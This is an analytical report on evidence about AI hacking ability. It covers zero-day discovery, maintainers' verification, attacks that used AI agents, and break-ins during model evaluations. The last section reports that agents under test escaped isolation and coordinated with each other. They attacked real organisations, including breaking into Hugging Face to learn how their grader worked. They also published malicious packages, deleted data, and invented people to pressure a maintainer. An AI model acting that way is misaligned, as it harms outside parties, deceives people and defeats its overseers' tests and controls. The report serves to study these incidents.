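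The test used a real network but did not reproduce the conditions of a real attack. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the ranking is weak evidence of who could have stayed hidden. Everyone started with a student-level account, and the rules barred destructive actions and attempts to trick staff, which criminals use freely. The scoring rewarded finding many flaws, while an intruder may need only one good route to the data. Ten hours is also short for work that usually takes one to two weeks. The professionals submitted new flaws throughout their time, whereas Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS was built to keep working, but Lin and colleagues did not test whether it would have held second place for a week.

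## Flaws found by AI in real software

Developers and security companies now use AI agents to search the source code of widely used programs for zero-days. These searches avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks. The model cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody had published it, and the program's maintainers can confirm the flaw without relying on a tester's grading program. As with the Firefox searches mentioned earlier, however, the number of flaws found does not show how many the model missed.

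### What Anthropic reported in April

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on finding zero-days because the model had mostly saturated Anthropic's benchmarks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was given a program's source code in an environment cut off from the internet and briefly asked to find a vulnerability. Another copy of the model then screened out trivial findings.

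Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but they note that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

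The claim of thousands more flaws of high or critical severity rested on weaker evidence. It was extrapolated from 198 reports that contractors working for Anthropic had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

Maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic kept the rest secret to avoid helping attackers. It published hashes for some of them. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document produces a different code. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, readers can use the hash to check that the text hasn't changed, but they still need someone else to confirm whether the flaw is real.

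### How the count shrinks

Normally, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainers. They triage it, which means deciding whether it is real, whether an attacker could use it and how urgent it is. Then they write and release a fix, and often publish an advisory or a CVE record. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that Anthropic searches, so Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings first. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for all its Claude models, which stood as follows on 2 November:

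| Stage | Findings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 17% |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 | 16% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 10% |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 | 1.7% |

The largest drop, from the first row to the second, reflects a shortage of reviewers rather than a high error rate. The firms judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be valid, but that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 because Anthropic prioritizes candidates that look most severe. The rows are not a strict sequence, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check. The "valid" category also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

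The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) criticised the small number of fixes early on. He complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the figures for 22 May, which were 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known fixes. Anthropic gave three explanations in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its programme for giving defenders early access to the model: most reports were still within the customary 90 days that finders wait before publishing, some fixes go unannounced, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

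The first explanation no longer works for those reports. Even if all 629 fixes made by November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known fix after more than five months. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the real share may be somewhat lower. Overload probably explains much of the delay, because organisations that repair their own code are far quicker. Anthropic reports that a single version of Firefox included Mozilla's fixes for all 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Some maintainers may also have decided that the flaws weren't worth fixing.

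Severity ratings also often fall when people review them. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged about 91% to be real, but only 62% to deserve the rating. Maintainers were stricter still. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Maintainers may be tempted to play down flaws in their own work, but they also know best which parts of a program an attacker can reach.

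Garrity, of the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also found bookkeeping problems. Anthropic's summary listed 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger listed only 202, fewer than the 245 entries marked as withdrawn. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates. These errors cast some doubt on the exact counts, but none is large enough to change the conclusion that thousands of the defects are real.

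### What maintainers say

The most detailed account from a maintainer comes from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) says that someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl in May and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation explains. The scan also found about twenty bugs that the model had not called vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives.

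In November, curl joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the service delivered 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The curl team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and four as mistakes.

Curl's 11% acceptance rate is far below the outside firms' 94%, largely because the firms mainly check whether a defect is real, while curl's team also checks whether it matters for security. The scanner had identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 curl cases (91%), which is close to the firms' rate. Anthropic's totals are therefore better read as counts of real defects, an unknown share of which maintainers would recognise as vulnerabilities. That share is probably higher in most projects than in curl, because other tools had already searched curl thoroughly and its team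 had recently raised the threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

AI-generated reports used to be much worse. Reports of invented flaws, which maintainers call "slop", contributed to curl's decision to end its bug bounty. Stenberg writes that such reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, although AI tools still produce overly long reports and, like human reporters, are bad at distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs. The Linux kernel's maintainers noticed the same change. Willison (2026) quotes one maintainer, Willy Tarreau, as saying that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most were now correct.

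Good reports take more work than bad ones, because maintainers have to act on them. By late spring, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg and the other maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. Linux creator Linus Torvalds, quoted in Tom's Hardware, asked people who find flaws with AI to write a patch as well.

Tarreau also described duplicate reports of the same bug from different people, which are new and now arrive daily. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is early evidence that different searchers' discoveries overlap, and Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted researchers to measure that overlap. A large overlap helps defenders who fix flaws promptly, but it makes a long queue of unreported flaws more dangerous, because someone else is more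 likely to find them in the meantime.

Anthropic's figures are not unusual. The security company Trail of Bits has reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source projects, and maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23%. Anthropic's comparable figure is 12% of reported flaws. Trail of Bits also prepares fixes, which saves maintainers work and may explain some of the difference. The number of its findings also falls after review. Stenberg wrote in June that a Trail of Bits engineer, working with OpenAI, had spent a week on curl and listed 22 issues. The team was then treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

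### Could cheaper models do the same?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the alarm over Mythos Preview as "BS from self-delusion". He was replying to a post by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, according to TelecomLive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. That post, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, is more careful than the reply. It argues that success depends mainly on the system around a model, which chooses where to look and checks the results. With such a system, cheap models that search everywhere may find more flaws than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

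Fort tested this by giving small models the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight models, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Only one fully worked out the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. But Fort had picked out the relevant code for them and added some context, while Mythos Preview had to find the faulty passage itself. Fort acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the small models could have found the flaws alone.

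The models also raised false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each, and they still reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. The error rate on ordinary functions should be well below that, because repaired code closely resembles faulty code. But even a low rate produces many false alarms, because sound code is so much more common than faulty code. In a program with 10,000 functions, one of them flawed, a model that wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones will raise about 100 false alarms. Fort answers that the surrounding system must filter out the errors, which is reasonable, but the test did not include such a system.

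Other testers repeated the exercise but gave the models less help. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports that three leading models and two open-source ones all missed two of the flaws unless given extremely revealing hints. Vidoc Security got better results by having models review code in pieces. Claude Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never found the OpenBSD one. Both models only partly reproduced two other findings. The set-up evidently matters a lot, as Fort argues. But all these testers already knew that a flaw existed and roughly where, which can influence how they divide the code and when they stop searching. Semgrep's *Mythos* adds that finding a flaw after its publication proves little unless the tester also measures false positives.

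The sceptics' best evidence comes from real discoveries. AISLE had been finding zero-days with various models since mid-2025. By April 2026, it had been credited with over 180 CVE records, 15 of them in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE's system and two other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl before Mythos Preview scanned it. That scan did not find everything. The curl project had confirmed about 30 vulnerabilities for the year by around the end of May and 81 by November, one of them of high severity. Some may be in newer code, and many people were searching, whereas Mythos Preview had made a single scan. Still, Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier tools and called the hype "primarily marketing".

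So Mythos Preview was not the only way to find serious flaws in well-tested software, and it remains unclear how much better it was than the alternatives. Its advantage may depend on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 set-ups at finding one type of access-control mistake in web applications, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run. But Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others, and Mythos was looking for many other types of flaw at the same time.

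### Allowing for commercial interest

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells the model, AISLE and Semgrep sell security tools that compete with it, and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Ignoring them all would leave little evidence, so it is better to ask how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim it supports were false.

A few confirmed flaws can be stronger evidence of a model's ability than a claim of thousands, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a reader thinks a new model is equally likely to be a large advance or a small one. Its developer would probably announce a breakthrough either way, say with a probability of 95% if the advance is large and 80% if it is small. The announcement should then raise the reader's confidence in a large advance only from 50% to 54%. Suppose instead that maintainers of well-tested software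 confirm a decades-old flaw that the model found, and that the probability of this is 60% after a large advance and 5% after a small one. The confirmation should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 92%.

By this standard, reports of flaws that maintainers have fixed and described in public can be trusted almost fully. The outside firms' verdicts deserve somewhat less trust, because Anthropic pays the firms, and the model's own severity ratings deserve much less. Even if every published finding is genuine, a company can choose which ones to publish. Admissions that hurt the author's case deserve extra weight. For example, Fort published the embarrassing results on repaired code, and Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw that Mythos Preview could not exploit.

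Outside checks by maintainers and Garrity weakened the claims about severity, while AISI's tests of the same model on simulated networks supported the claim of a real advance. Some outside evaluations are only partly independent, however. Anthropic supported the development of both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview initially came first. This support doesn't seem to have permanently biased the benchmarks, since OpenAI's models later scored higher on both.

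### From a flaw to an attack

The sceptics' case is weakest on exploits. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment. These worked against the engine running on its own, so they would not have been enough to take over a complete browser. Fort asked small models to reason about exploits but not to build them, and accepts that Mythos Preview stood out on exploits. Mythos Preview also has a large lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench.

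Even for Mythos Preview, finding a flaw was much easier than exploiting it. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model started from about 7,000 points in open-source programs and caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels of severity, but it took complete control of only ten targets. None of the three zero-days that Carlini and colleagues describe at length gave control of a machine. One let an attacker crash it, one would probably be hard to exploit, and the model failed to exploit the third. Mythos Preview did, however, write an exploit for the FreeBSD flaw without human help, and that exploit gave full control of the machine.

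None of this work involved attacking a real victim, and the discoveries let maintainers fix the flaws for everyone. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run but warn that attackers could have the advantage at first.

Owners may also struggle to install an existing fix. IT staff at a large American power infrastructure company once asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's library that their security scanner had flagged as vulnerable. He couldn't help because another program had installed the copy, and only that program's makers could safely replace it. The company first had to find out which program it was.

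## Reported attacks by criminals and states using AI

Tests show what AI agents can do for an evaluator. Investigators have to study the traces of real attacks to learn whether criminals and states use agents, and what damage they do with them. People ordered these attacks, whereas some models have broken into systems during testing without being told to.

### How investigators learn about attacks

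Threat-intelligence reports come mostly from AI developers, security firms and governments, and each of them sees a different part of an attack.

A developer can read an attacker's exchanges with its own models but cannot see what the attacker does by hand or with other companies' models. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers who used ARTEX, a freely available framework for running hacking agents, mostly connected it to Chinese models. American developers would not have seen the attacks that used those models.

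A security firm hired to investigate a break-in can examine the victim's machines and records, and can often establish which systems the intruder reached and what data they took. But it rarely sees the attacker's computer, so it usually has to infer that AI was involved from signs such as the speed of the attack or the style of the code.

A government can combine reports from many victims with its own intelligence, which helps it identify the people or state responsible for an attack. It often keeps that intelligence secret, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion.

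Some of the most direct evidence exists only because attackers were careless. Ahmed (2026), in *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*, describes seven unprotected servers that held attackers' AI chats and stolen login details. The security company SOCRadar linked the servers to affiliates of two ransomware gangs. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a novice who reportedly broke into 14 companies with AI agents and left serious gaps in the work. Investigators probably learn much less about careful attackers.

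Reports from different organisations may also rest on the same evidence. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, notes that the FBI's alert cites outside research. The same claim from a security firm and from the FBI may therefore be only one piece of evidence.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't give grounds. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. During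 a ten-day investigation, it banned the accounts it found and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests, and patterns of activity. It does not show a calculation or define a unit of work.

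Claude's share of the work depends on how it is measured. Anthropic gives approximate times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work in each. Its share would be much lower if we counted only the decisions that determined where the attack went next. The examples support the claim that people rarely stepped in, but not that the campaign would have been 80 to 90% as successful without human involvement.

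Anthropic also argues that the operation's speed, which reached several actions per second, proves that the AI was working autonomously. But ordinary hacking scripts are just as fast, so speed alone proves only that software was issuing the commands. The records of Claude's sessions would be much better evidence of which decisions were made by Claude and which by its human operators, but Anthropic's report does not include them.

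When used for espionage, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's account of these errors is more credible because it reflects badly on its own product. It is also consistent with the test on a university network, where the ARTEMIS agent reported some flaws that were not valid.

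Critics objected that Anthropic had published almost no technical evidence. Its report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the fingerprints of malicious files. Security firms usually publish these traces. Other organisations can then search for them in their own systems, and researchers can use them to check the firm's account.

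The report does offer a partial answer. Anthropic had shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations. It also found that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so file fingerprints would have revealed little, since legitimate testers use those tools too. Neither point explains why Anthropic published no server addresses. By contrast, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists about a hundred internet addresses, with a warning that some may since have passed to innocent users. ("Super intelligence" here again just means AI.)

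Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that independent analysts found the group's tools unsophisticated and thought the novelty was in how it coordinated them and in the volume of work. These analysts were interpreting the campaign rather than investigating it again, so Anthropic is still the only source for the number of targets, the number of intrusions and Claude's share of the work. Other investigators have since found AI agents at work in real intrusions, which makes Anthropic's account easier to believe.

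### Three cases from 2026

The best-corroborated case is the use of ARTEX, a tool that its developer released in July 2026 and said was for authorised security testing. The FBI reports that attackers have used it since at least August, and that some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In South Korea, attackers who used it stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

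Several organisations have seen AI agents used in attacks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, has responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns tracked by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. Criminals' use of agents in real break-ins is therefore well established.

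The scale is much less certain. The FBI's December notice names no victims and gives no count of incidents. One version of its November alert says a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, a backup service, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. The version in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), printed six days later, says only that the compromise led to "attempted sign-ins". Because some attempts may have failed, the figure is not a reliable count of victims.

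Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet by early November. A later count found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October, so the withdrawal did not stop its spread. These counts don't establish how many attacks used ARTEX, because some of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and one panel could serve many attacks or none.

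**A zero-day planned for mass use.** In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google worked with the maker of the affected software and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

Google had no record of the criminals' conversations with a model, and did not believe that they had used its own model, Gemini. It inferred with "high confidence" that AI was involved because the code had a textbook-like layout, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error, a kind that language models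 are good at spotting, but human researchers find such errors too.

In November, Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run without a human in the loop. The evidence came from an attacker's exposed server (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). The server held a system called exploit_agent, which connected several AI agents to various models. It wrote exploits for flaws that developers had just patched, then launched them. The server also held stolen data, and information about the victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

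Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google claims only that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are two parts of an attack chain. Someone still had to build the system and start it. A note in its configuration called it a "pilot". Google identified the attackers as Russian-speaking from Russian comments in the code, and did not name a group or a state. The comments suggest that the attackers spoke Russian, but anyone could have written them to mislead investigators.

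The software is stronger evidence of automation than the style of a finished exploit, because investigators can see what the software does. However, neither Otto nor Markovic mentions a second organisation that has examined the server, or says how many of the break-ins happened without human help.

Two months earlier, Google had not observed a fully autonomous attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Attackers may have become able to carry out such attacks in those two months. But Google found this system because someone had left a server exposed, so similar systems may already have been running undetected.

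Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI has so far helped attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, but does not yet get them into organisations with sound basic security. ARTEX and exploit_agent mostly fit that description. The zero-day from May would have been an exception because no patch existed, although the attackers would still have needed valid login details.

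### Deciding whether AI was involved

According to the FBI, signs that an AI agent is carrying out an attack include making decisions quickly, rapidly changing requests that have failed, and using new login details as it discovers them. Conventional automation can produce some of these signs, and an attacker who slows an agent down would produce fewer of them. The style of an attacker's code is also an unreliable sign. Many programmers now write ordinary software with AI, so criminals' code may look machine-written even if a person planned and carried out the attack.

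Coincidental timing can also mislead people. The FBI published its ARTEX alert during a run of disruptions, including a Microsoft 365 outage and a nationwide halt to US flights. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the disruptions to ARTEX, and technical faults explained several of them.

The security writer Daniel Miessler has tried to grade the evidence for each reported case. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) introduced a public tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which contained 289 reported attacks by 17 November. The tracker covers break-ins and fraud with faked voices and video.

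| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence that attackers used AI? | Confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110, suspected in 33 |
| How much did the AI do? | Ran the attack in 25 cases, ran part of it in 67, assisted a person in 197 |
| Do several independent publishers report it? | Yes in 57 cases |

A case is "confirmed" here if the victim, a government, the model's developer or the main investigator says that attackers used AI and has suitable evidence. Nobody else needs to have checked the claim. Only about a fifth of the cases have reports from two or more independent publishers, and even these reports may draw on the same investigation.

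For many purposes, including judging the threat, it is becoming more useful to ask how much AI helped attackers than whether they used it at all. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat-intelligence group, says that all attackers can now be assumed to use AI in some way. If so, the term "AI-assisted" covers both an attack in which a model translated one email and an attack that an agent ran from start to finish.

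### Explaining a rise in attacks

A rise in attacks is harder to attribute to AI than a single attack is. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that it may have other causes. Criminals may have found a new way to collect ransoms, for instance, or a war may have given states more reason to spy.

Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and 8 a month in 2025. If zero-days appeared independently at a steady 11 a month, there would be 22 or more in only about one month in 440. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rise, though more plausible than this calculation suggests, because a single group may use several zero-days in one campaign. Even if the rise is real, the count does not show what caused it. More attackers may be using AI to search for zero-days, or defenders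 may have become better at noticing them.

Defenders' use of AI also complicates the evidence, because when they find and publish more flaws, attackers have more to choose from even without using AI. Markovic reports that disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. The exploit count is unreliable, however. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most did not work.

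Miessler's tracker has a steeper trend, from 27 reported cases in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The share in which AI did some of the attack work itself rose from none to 16% and then 45%. The tracker's own introduction warns that its counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up. A simple calculation shows how much this can matter:

published cases = attacks with AI × chance of detection × chance of recognising AI × chance of publication

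Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 attacks with AI in a year. Victims detect half, and investigators recognise AI in 10% of those and publish a fifth of these cases, so the public hears of 10. If investigators learn to recognise AI in 30% of detected attacks, the public hears of 30 the next year, although the number of attacks has not changed.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to count all break-ins in a fixed group of organisations, whether or not anyone suspects AI. An insurer or security firm that monitors the same few thousand companies every month could do this. Investigators could also re-examine case files from 2023 and 2024 using today's criteria for recognising AI, ideally without knowing each case's date. If they found many AI-assisted attacks that the original investigations missed, better recognition would explain part of the reported rise.

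Sudden changes in access to AI models could help researchers establish whether AI affects attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide in June 2026, after an American export-control order. If attackers had depended on those models, attacks that benefit most from AI should have fallen relative to other kinds. Such a fall would be good evidence that the models mattered, but its absence would be harder to interpret because attackers could have switched to other models. Researchers could similarly compare how fast intruders moved before and after the release of ARTEX.

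The most informative evidence would combine a developer's logs of what the model did with a victim's records of what happened as a result. Investigators who matched the two could measure how long each stage of the attack took and how often a person stepped in. They could then compare these attacks with similar ones by people without agents, which would give a better estimate of AI's contribution than a percentage based on the volume of requests.

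### What a lack of detected attacks means

If only 1% of attacks using AI became public, a year with 100 such attacks would have a 37% chance of producing no public reports. A year without reports would therefore be weak evidence about whether attackers were using AI on a modest scale. It would be strong evidence against 1,000 attacks, because the chance of no reports would then be less than one in 20,000. But this reasoning depends on the 1% figure, which is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

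Investigators probably miss some kinds of attack more than others. Google's analysts say that today's agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", the FBI says that ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic, and GPT-6 Astra got a mediocre score for evasion in Irregular's tests. If agents are generally this easy to notice, a lack of detected attacks could be good evidence that few have occurred. But investigators can describe only the attacks they have found, so their sample leaves out quiet ones. A defender who notices an intrusion may also never find out that an agent was behind it.

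Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) quotes Hultquist as saying that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". This guess is reasonable, because Google would have had much less reason to suspect AI in the case it reported in May if the criminals had deleted the explanatory notes and the invented severity score. But it comes from a company that sells security services, and it gives no basis for estimating how many such zero-days remain undiscovered.

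## Unplanned break-ins during model testing

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and AISI began to report that models taking hacking tests had attacked real people or organisations outside the tests. Nobody had ordered these attacks, whereas the criminals and spies in threat-intelligence reports attacked on purpose.

### The incidents

OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, the set of exploit-writing tasks, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that first looked for shortcuts had impossible tasks, which the test's designers had not realised. The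 agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked.

The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, too many to read themselves. Their counts are approximate because they left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable".

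Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared on 30 July, and in September Anthropic added a fourth incident. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. One outside partner had built all four tests. Forkast names it as Irregular. The outcomes were:

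- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and went on to enter a security vendor's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model got into outsiders' accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task.

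AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the test within an hour. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the test's 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, neither of which involved deceiving people, according to OpenAI's account in Alspach (2026), *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*.

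Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a BBC report from August that Meta's AI had hacked another company. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### What real targets add

AISI did not plant an attack route through the simulated network Zero Energy, but it still decided what the network contained. Hugging Face was a live system run by real staff, with the defences its owners had chosen to pay for. The break-ins therefore answer the objection that models succeed only on artificial targets.

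*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that it is often unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another. Success on a simulated network may not carry over to a real company, and success against one real company, as in these incidents, may not carry over to the next. An agent on the open internet can try many systems and needs to break into only one, so a break-in shows that some reachable system was weak enough, but not that a particular bank or hospital would be. The Opus 4.7 case is a little more informative on this point because four separate runs all attacked the same company.

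In these incidents, the agents also worked for long periods and sometimes together. Anthropic's seven runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. OpenAI's agents divided work among themselves, and some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. A test that scores each agent separately would not measure this ability.

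There is less evidence that agents can fool people. The maintainer in AISI's incident rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI still thought the margin was narrow in several cases. Forkast reports that one of the 15 installations of Mythos 5's package was by a security company's scanner, so the count doesn't represent 15 deceived people.

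The evaluators had switched off the models' usual safeguards, so these incidents do not show what the models would do with those safeguards on. Anthropic later checked its three main incidents and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three. That is encouraging, but the models had not been trying to get past those filters, as a criminal would.

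A human attacker might also do better or worse than these agents. Criminals would pick victims with money or valuable data, whereas the agents were after test answers and information about a grader. But few criminals could run hundreds of agents for days, and some of OpenAI's agents used an unreleased model that was unusually persistent. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing just to investigate.

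### Why a denominator matters

How alarming seven break-ins are depends on how many test runs there were. AISI's incident is the most useful for judging how often models behave this way, because AISI published the number of runs and the models tested. The table uses exact 95% intervals, as do the results on simulated networks.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
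|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The overall figure of 8% doesn't describe any of the models well. It would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the other models less.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume independent runs. The runs were not independent, since one agent left accounts and materials online with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. Still, the 21% rate applies only to Mythos 5 in one unusual test,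 and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Anthropic published large totals too, but they are hard to use. Its July review covered 141,006 runs and found six that had compromised real organisations, TechSpot reports, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate for Mythos 5 is nearly 5,000 times as high. The two organisations' versions of Mythos 5 were presumably much the same, so most of the gap must come from what each organisation counted. Anthropic's total combines several models and many tasks, and it counts runs in which Anthropic believed Claude *could* have reached the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, many unrelated to hacking, and confirmed seven such runs in all. That works out at one in 69 million, but the rate is this low only because most of the added transcripts gave the model little opportunity to attack anyone. A useful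 denominator would include only a given model's hacking tests in which it had a working internet connection.

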